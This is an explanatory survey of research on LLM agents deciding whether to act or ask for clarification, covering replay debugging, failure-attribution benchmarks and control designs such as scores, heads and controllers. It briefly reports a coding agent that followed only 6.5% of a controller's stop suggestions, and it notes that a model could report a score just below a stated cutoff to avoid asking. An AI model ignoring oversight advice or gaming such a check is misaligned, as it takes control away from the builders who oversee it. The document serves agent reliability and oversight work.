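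The right change depends on the explanation being tested:

| Suspected explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Something missing from the prompt | Restore the missing instruction or fact | The model asks more often |
| Wrong judgment | Add "I haven't chosen a day" to the request | The model asks more often |
| Right judgment, not followed | State in the prompt that the date is missing, and have the model choose only the action | The model still often books |
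| Parsing fault | Run the saved reply through the parser | The parsed result differs from the reply |
| Program ignored the result | Give the program a handwritten "ask" reply | The program still books |

The last two tests don't call a model, and usually one run is enough, so it makes sense to do them first.

### What replay cannot show

Replay shows how a model tends to behave with a given prompt, but not why one call turned out as it did. If the model asks 70% of the time, the original booking may have been one of the other 30%. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a real defect, random sampling or a condition in the environment. The unchanged reruns help narrow this down. If the model asks in all of them, the builder has reason to suspect an unlucky sample or a difference between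 the saved request and the original.

A single rerun proves little. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, none of the four replies they could compare matched the original, but a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 replies exactly. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either. When Gurram ran GPT-4o mini twice on the same tasks at that setting, about 15% of the results changed between correct and incorrect.

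Longer replays are harder because the agent's surroundings have to be restored too. In another test with their scripted agent, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored exact copies of the saved simulation and compared them with the original run. When they set a fifth of tool calls to fail, the copies behaved differently from the original at 20 of 24 points but always matched one another. The saved copy didn't include the position of the random number generator that decided which calls failed. Restoring it removed every difference. Builders should compare replays with the original run, not just with each other.

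One way to avoid the problem is to reuse the recorded tool results. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) did this in *EDGE* when they repaired one error in a run and checked whether later errors went away. Any change then had to come from the agent's reasoning. But recorded results can't show what would have happened if the agent had made a different call. For example, if the agent has already booked a meeting, removing the booking from the conversation but not from the calendar creates a situation that could never have arisen.

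Replay also can't show whether asking was the right choice, because that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. As with any test of a self-check, the builder should try the change on complete requests too.

### Finding the decisive step in a long run

Before replaying a long run, someone has to decide which step to replay. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*, and they usually look for the *decisive step*, the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. A missing question is probably especially hard to locate, because the trace contains no faulty output at the point where the agent should have asked.

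Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on expert-labeled failures in the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A tool returned the correct table at step 12, the agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

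The table compares DeFA with a plain prompt that has the model read the whole run at once. Both used GLM-5.2. Who&When Pro is a larger benchmark from 2026, and Deng and colleagues tested on 300 of its text-based runs.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step | Who&When Pro, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
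| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

On the original benchmark, the plain prompt usually got close to the labeled step but rarely chose it exactly. That may be enough for someone who will read the surrounding steps anyway. Results are worse on some other data, such as the AgentErrata set of failures. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, its own method found the right step there in 28–31% of cases and a plain prompt did so in 2–4%.

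The high scores on *Who&When Pro* call for some caution because its errors are artificial. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and injecting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only the injected errors that turn a success into a failure. This gives good grounds for labeling the injected step as the cause of the failure, but that step can look different from the others.

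Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that it often does. They trained a simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time and couldn't compare steps. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, it found 95–100% of the injected errors. One of these systems supplies more than half of the benchmark's text runs. In the other, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the whole run and found only 56–59%, so a program that doesn't understand the task can outperform them. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

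A third benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with natural ones. A similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Results on natural errors are therefore a better guide for a builder who wants to diagnose real failures.

Natural failures can be hard to label because people may disagree about the cause, even though they usually agree on whether a run failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether a computer-using agent had completed its task in 89–99% of runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that earlier work found models bad at finding them largely because its benchmarks were limited. A run can also contain many mistakes. According to *CatchBench*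 (2026), the TRAIL benchmark has 841 labeled errors in 148 traces, an average of nearly six per trace.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used replay to check four leading models' labels of the first mistake in 107 failed coding-agent runs. They restarted the agents from different points in these runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. Models from different families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases, and for 66% of the labels, the chance of success didn't drop at the marked step. The newest models also marked mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs. Many of the marked steps may have been real mistakes that the agent could still recover from. A model's choice of step is therefore a reasonable place to start a replay, but it doesn't establish the cause of the failure.

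### Measuring the effect of a planted error

Researchers can also plant a known error and measure how often it spoils the result. Gurram did this with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools, in a study first posted in April 2026 and since revised. The program intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right form, such as Manchester for London. Gurram compared each altered run with one where the same model did the same task without interference. The study covered 1,085 such pairs from seven models, most of which date from 2024 or earlier.

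The wrong argument raised the error rate by about 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where every call executed without an error, the increase was 44.7 points, but that isn't a clean estimate of the effect because the subset depends on what happened after the change. Agents seldom recovered, and in 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

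Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini seemed unaffected because of other problems with their tool calls, not because they were good at catching errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs, mostly because of the parsing problem described earlier, so there was usually no call to corrupt. GPT-4o mini often wrote calls that failed validation.

The measured effect also depended on how Gurram scored the answers. The main results came from code that checked the executed calls and compared the values in each answer with what the tools should have returned. When three LLM judges scored the same runs by majority vote, the increase was only 2.5 points. The judges had only descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" to compare the answers with, so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was correct. An earlier version of the study reported that errors spread with a probability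 of about 0.62, but Gurram withdrew that figure after finding that the calculation didn't measure this.

The planted values all had a valid form, so Gurram suggests having code compare each call's arguments with the user's request, though the study didn't test this properly. For the meeting with Jack, this check would flag tomorrow's date because the user never mentioned a day.

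## Moving the decision out of the model's answer

Code that flags a date the user never mentioned takes one small decision away from the model. A builder can move much more of the choice between acting and asking out of the call that writes the answer. The model can report a score for code to act on, a second model can decide whether to ask, a small trained component can read the first model's internal activations, or a controller can choose the next move. These options are ordered from the one that moves the least out of that call to the one that moves the most.

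### Scores the model reports

The smallest change keeps the single call and adds a number to its output. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model score how underspecified the request is before choosing an action. A score of 0 means the request has one correct interpretation, 0.5 means it leaves open something the user probably cares about, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if the score is 0.5 or higher. After choosing its action, the model also reports how confident it is that the action will help.

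The scores are separate because an agent shopping for "a shirt" may be unsure for different reasons. It should compare shirts carefully if many look equally good, and ask the user for a size if they haven't given one.

Matsnev tested five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. About half of the requests lacked a detail, such as a color or where to put a mug. The other agents could also ask questions but reported only a confidence score. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines the share of underspecified requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that concerned such requests. The last row is a calculation for comparison and wasn't part of the study.

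| Agent | Shop | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Confidence score, kept in the conversation | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asks | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate score clearly helped, but F1 doesn't count the cases where an agent is right not to ask, so an agent that always asks scores well. Accuracy is more informative here. With the separate score, the agents treated about 68% of the household requests correctly, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks, but only about 49% of the shop requests.

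The right cutoff also depended on the model. On household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. The extra scoring may also have interfered with the task itself. Average success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, and DeepSeek's success on the household tasks with missing details fell from 54.0% to 22.9%.

Matsnev's prompt tells the model which score triggers a question, so a model inclined to act could simply report 0.4. A builder can leave the cutoff out of the prompt and have code apply it, with a lower cutoff for riskier actions:

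```
reply = call_model(request)

if reply.action == "ask" or reply.uncertainty >= cutoff[reply.action]:
    ask_user(reply.question)
else:
    run(reply.action)
```

The model has to write a question every time for this to work, in case the code needs one.

An agent can't decide whether to ask from an uncertainty score alone, even an accurate one. Suppose a user hasn't said whether they want the cheapest flight or the fastest, and one flight is both. The request is ambiguous, but the agent can book that flight without asking. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that models often intervene even when, as here, one action suits every possible preference. If no flight meets the user's limits, asking which preference matters more won't help, so the agent should propose relaxing a limit.

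### A second model that decides whether to ask

A separate model can specialize in asking useful questions. One measure of usefulness is *information gain*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If the possible goals have probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose the meeting with Jack is equally likely to be on Tuesday or Wednesday, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The question "Is it on Tuesday?" has two possible answers, and either one tells us the day, so the information gain is 1 bit. "Is it urgent?" also has two possible answers. If "yes" makes Tuesday 80% likely and "no" makes Wednesday 80% likely, either answer leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.28 bits.

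Unlike the value of information, information gain doesn't depend on the stakes. If the agent thinks "Sync" and "Catch-up" are equally likely to be the right title for the event, asking which to use also gains 1 bit, although the answer hardly matters.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write such questions for other agents. It runs after each tool call, reads the conversation and the tool's result, and either writes a question or stays silent. Like CIGAsk's reward for useful questions, the training reward measures how much the answer raises the log-probability of the correct result, here the user's true goal. Staying silent gets a reward of 0. If the meeting is on Tuesday, a "yes" to "Is it urgent?" gets $\log_2(0.8/0.5)=0.68$, while a misleading "no" gets $\log_2(0.2/0.5)=-1.32$.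 "Yes" is four times as likely as "no" in this case, so the average reward is 0.28, the same as the information gain.

The table shows how often five agents completed customer-service tasks from vague requests, on average.

| Model asking the questions | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

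The small trained model asked fewer questions than the larger untrained one and helped more. Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 points over asking no questions, but their results for the individual agents average 3.4. The larger gain comes from only 50 airline tasks.

Better questions could help one of the agents only slightly. Providing the full request at the start raised its success rate from 15.4% to 18%, and the trained model raised it to 17.8%. Most of that agent's failures had causes other than missing information.

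Because the second model runs after a tool call, it can help an agent recover from a failed lookup but can't stop a wrong booking. To prevent such mistakes, a builder would also have to run the second model before any irreversible call.

### A component that reads activations

As a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The earlier studies of models that failed to act on what they knew suggest that activations can contain information that doesn't appear in the answer. In *Multi-Head Latent Control*, Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks, or heads, to read the activations without changing the model.

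One head estimates whether the model can handle the task. If its score is below 0.8, a larger model takes over. The other head gives separate scores for asking the user, calling a tool and declining. If the highest score is above 0.5, the program takes that action. Otherwise, it uses the model's answer. The heads read the activations from the model's reply, so the program has to hold back any tool call in that reply until the heads have scored the reply.

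When2Call is a benchmark where the right response may be an answer, a tool call, a question or a refusal. The second head raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on it from 52.7% to 65.1% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 57.9% to 69.5%. The head was also trained on When2Call, so these results don't show how well it would handle other kinds of requests.

In a test on trivia questions, the first head decided when to search the web. Qwen3.5-9B searched 39 times by itself and 357 times with the head, and its score rose from 0.624 to 0.858. The number of needed searches it missed fell from 376 to 142. These counts equal the number of wrong answers per thousand questions, as they do for the other four models. The scoring therefore seems to assume that every search finds the right answer, but real searches sometimes fail.

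Reading activations works better than trying to change them. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) pushed models' activations toward calling a tool, asking or declining. For Gemma 2, the best of these methods produced the right decision in 46.3% of cases, compared with 65.7% for an ordinary prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the two were about even, but prompting led to more successful tool calls after the user supplied the missing information.

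### A controller that picks the next move

A controller chooses the action instead of the language model, which it calls only when needed. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) describes REFLEX, a system in which a specialized model called Jev picks an action from a fixed list and outputs a confidence score. If the score is at least 0.5 and the program can carry out the action, the program does so. Otherwise, a strong LLM chooses what to do.

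On 100 simulated tasks, REFLEX succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the strong LLM alone, and made 72.7% fewer calls to the strong LLM. But Jev was much better at choosing tools than at deciding whether to ask for clarification. It replaced 99% of the strong LLM's decisions about which tool to use but only 28% of its 18 decisions about clarification. On an outside benchmark, Jev picked the right function 98.4% of the time but was right about whether to call one only 52.0% of the time. Its average confidence in the unnecessary calls was 0.778, so even a cutoff of 0.7 would let many of them through.

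In longer customer-service conversations, a simpler design in which a cheap LLM could call the strong one when unsure did about as well as REFLEX. It succeeded on 91.7% of 60 tasks at about 4 cents each, while REFLEX succeeded on 85.0% at about 6 cents each. The difference in success could be due to chance.

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, calculate the best moves in advance. They call an LLM run this way a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman's equation for the best action in each situation. Their main test simulates a phone company's customer support, where most of the agent's moves are questions to the customer. They build the controller in four steps:

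1. Simple rules read each message and record a few facts, such as whether the problem is fixed and which checks remain.
2. Past cases show how common each fault is and how many customer turns each check takes.
3. A standard algorithm calculates the best move for each combination of facts.
4. During a conversation, the controller makes that move itself, and the LLM writes a reply only when the facts don't determine what to send.

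In a simplified example, a customer can't send picture messages. Roaming is a problem in 75% of past cases and takes one turn to check. Airplane mode is a problem in 50% and takes one turn, and the network setting is a problem in 50% and takes two. Dividing each probability by the number of turns gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the controller checks roaming first by asking about travel, then asks about airplane mode and then the network setting.

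With the last version of this controller, Qwen3.8-27B solved 109 of 114 tasks, compared with 33 by itself. The controller helped because it made every check. Their order mattered little, since a random order did almost as well in an earlier test. In 73 of the 81 tasks Qwen failed by itself, it handed the customer to a human when the controller would still have had something to try.

The researchers' simulated coding task shows why it can help to have the model estimate probabilities but let an algorithm make the choice. When an algorithm chose the moves using an LLM's probability estimates, the average task took 29.9 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. When LLMs chose the moves themselves, it took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. The LLM's estimates were good enough, and the extra time came from how the models acted on the information they had. However, Claude wrote the simulation, and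 real decisions are rarely so well defined.

### Advice and enforcement

A builder could also put the controller's plan in the prompt and let the model follow it. Vatsa and Eiers compared the two approaches on another 114 support tasks, all with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Version | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Plan in the prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Plan and exact messages in the prompt | 99 | 19.4 |
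| Plan in the prompt, with reasoning | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller carries out the plan | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller, with reasoning when it calls the model | 112 | 0.76 |

With enough detail or reasoning, the model followed the plan about as successfully as the controller did, but it still had to make every decision itself.

Advice worked much worse in a test where a controller suggested when a coding agent should stop. The agent followed only 6.5% of the suggestions. Letting the controller stop the agent directly, which forces the agent to comply even when the controller is wrong, cut token use by 36.5%. The success rate was 40.0%, compared with 43.3% for the agent alone, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the savings came from 12 runs that were abandoned at the first step.

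The same applies to questions the agent asks the user. If the booking function won't run without a date from the user, the model can't ignore that rule, but a badly written rule will block complete requests every time.

### What each design costs

The table shows what each design requires and how much of the decision a builder can inspect.

| Design | Added while running | Needed beforehand | Visible in the trace | Still hidden |
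|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | A few more fields in the same call | A cutoff suited to the model | The score and the model's explanation | What actually produced the score |
| Second model | A call after each tool call | Training tasks with known goals | When it asked, and what | Why it asked or stayed silent |
| Heads on activations | Little computation, but the model writes its reply first | Labeled examples and access to the activations | The scores and cutoffs | What in the request raised or lowered a score |
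| Controller | Often fewer LLM calls | A list of moves, and past cases or a trained decision model | The chosen move, with its confidence or the recorded facts | Why a decision model chose it, and how the LLM wrote its own turns |

A logged score shows what the rule received, not why the estimator produced it. If the trace for the meeting with Jack records an uncertainty of 0.2 followed by a booking, the rule worked as designed and the estimate was wrong. Replaying the request with changes can help the builder find out why.

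The trained designs need labeled data, but training can reduce the number of calls needed later. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, reports that its model needs only one call per query after learning from uncertainty estimates that several models made over many calls. Heads need retraining for each new model, although this takes less than a day on one high-end GPU for a model with 9 billion parameters. They are impractical with most commercial models because the providers don't give customers access to the activations.

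Setting cutoffs requires estimates of the loss from each action. Vatsa and Eiers used a controller to handle failed software tests at Mozilla, where a failure might come from a faulty code change or an unreliable test. Ignoring a faulty change wastes two hours of a developer's time, undoing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person to investigate takes 15 minutes. If $b$ is the probability that the change is faulty, ignoring the failure has the lowest expected loss when $2b<0.25$, or $b<0.125$. Undoing the change has the lowest expected loss when $1-b<0.25$, or $b>0.75$. Between these cutoffs, the controller should ask a person.

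Estimates therefore need to be accurate mainly near the cutoffs. The controller acts instead of asking when an estimate rises from 0.7 to 0.8, but does nothing differently when it rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Its most confident estimates were right 72% of the time, just short of the 75% needed to justify undoing a change. Calibrating the weight it gave each piece of evidence lowered the cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16. But a one-line instruction to rerun the test once and then ask a person cost $13.23 per failure, so the controller had no clear advantage over it.

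Controllers also suit only some jobs. In phone support, the recorded facts determined what to send in 98% of Claude Opus 5.5's turns. They did so in only 15–22% of a Qwen agent's turns when it was fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, because most of that work was writing code that nobody could list in advance. A builder can measure this share from existing logs before building a controller.

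Even where a controller fits, someone has to write it. The researchers wrote 300 to 1,250 lines of Python for each domain's controller, and the phone-support version went through three rounds. With Claude Opus 5.5, it saved 48 cents per conversation, so a $1,000 controller would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations.

### Choosing a design

A retry loop is enough when the request contains everything the agent needs, code can recognize a correct result, and a failed attempt does no harm, as when the agent writes a function that must pass a good set of tests. It isn't enough for booking a meeting from a vague request, because the agent is missing information it needs.

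A self-check is enough when facts may be missing but mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, such as in a draft email or an event on the user's own calendar. It also suits requests too varied for anyone to list the required facts. The builder should still test it on matched pairs of requests.

A separate decision is worth considering when mistakes are expensive or hard to reverse, or when the same decision comes up often enough to repay the work. Suppose the self-check takes a wrong action in a share $e_1$ of requests and the separate component in a share $e_2$. If each wrong action costs $D$, the component adds $k$ per request in computing and unnecessary questions, and building it costs $B$, it pays for itself after

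$$N=\frac{B}{(e_1-e_2)D-k}$$

requests, provided that the denominator is positive. With made-up values of $e_1=4\%$, $e_2=1\%$, $k=\$0.10$ and $B=\$1{,}000$, this takes about 900 requests if a mistake costs $40 and 50,000 if it costs $4. If a mistake costs $3, the component never pays for itself.

Another reason to separate the decision from the model's answer is that several agents may need the same person's attention. A self-check inside one agent can't compare that agent's question with the others'. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes policies outside the agents that determine when each one searches, works or asks, and which question the person answers.

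The simplest form of separation is usually the best place to start. If the required facts fit on a short list, a rule like Sun's is enough. If no such list exists, a reported score is the next thing to try. Training a second model or a set of heads makes sense only with enough labeled cases to show that it beats the simpler version, and a full controller makes sense for a busy, repetitive workflow with good logs.

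These designs can also be combined. For example, an agent that books meetings could use a self-check to catch ordinary missing details, code to block invitations without a confirmed date, and a retry loop to fix badly formatted events.
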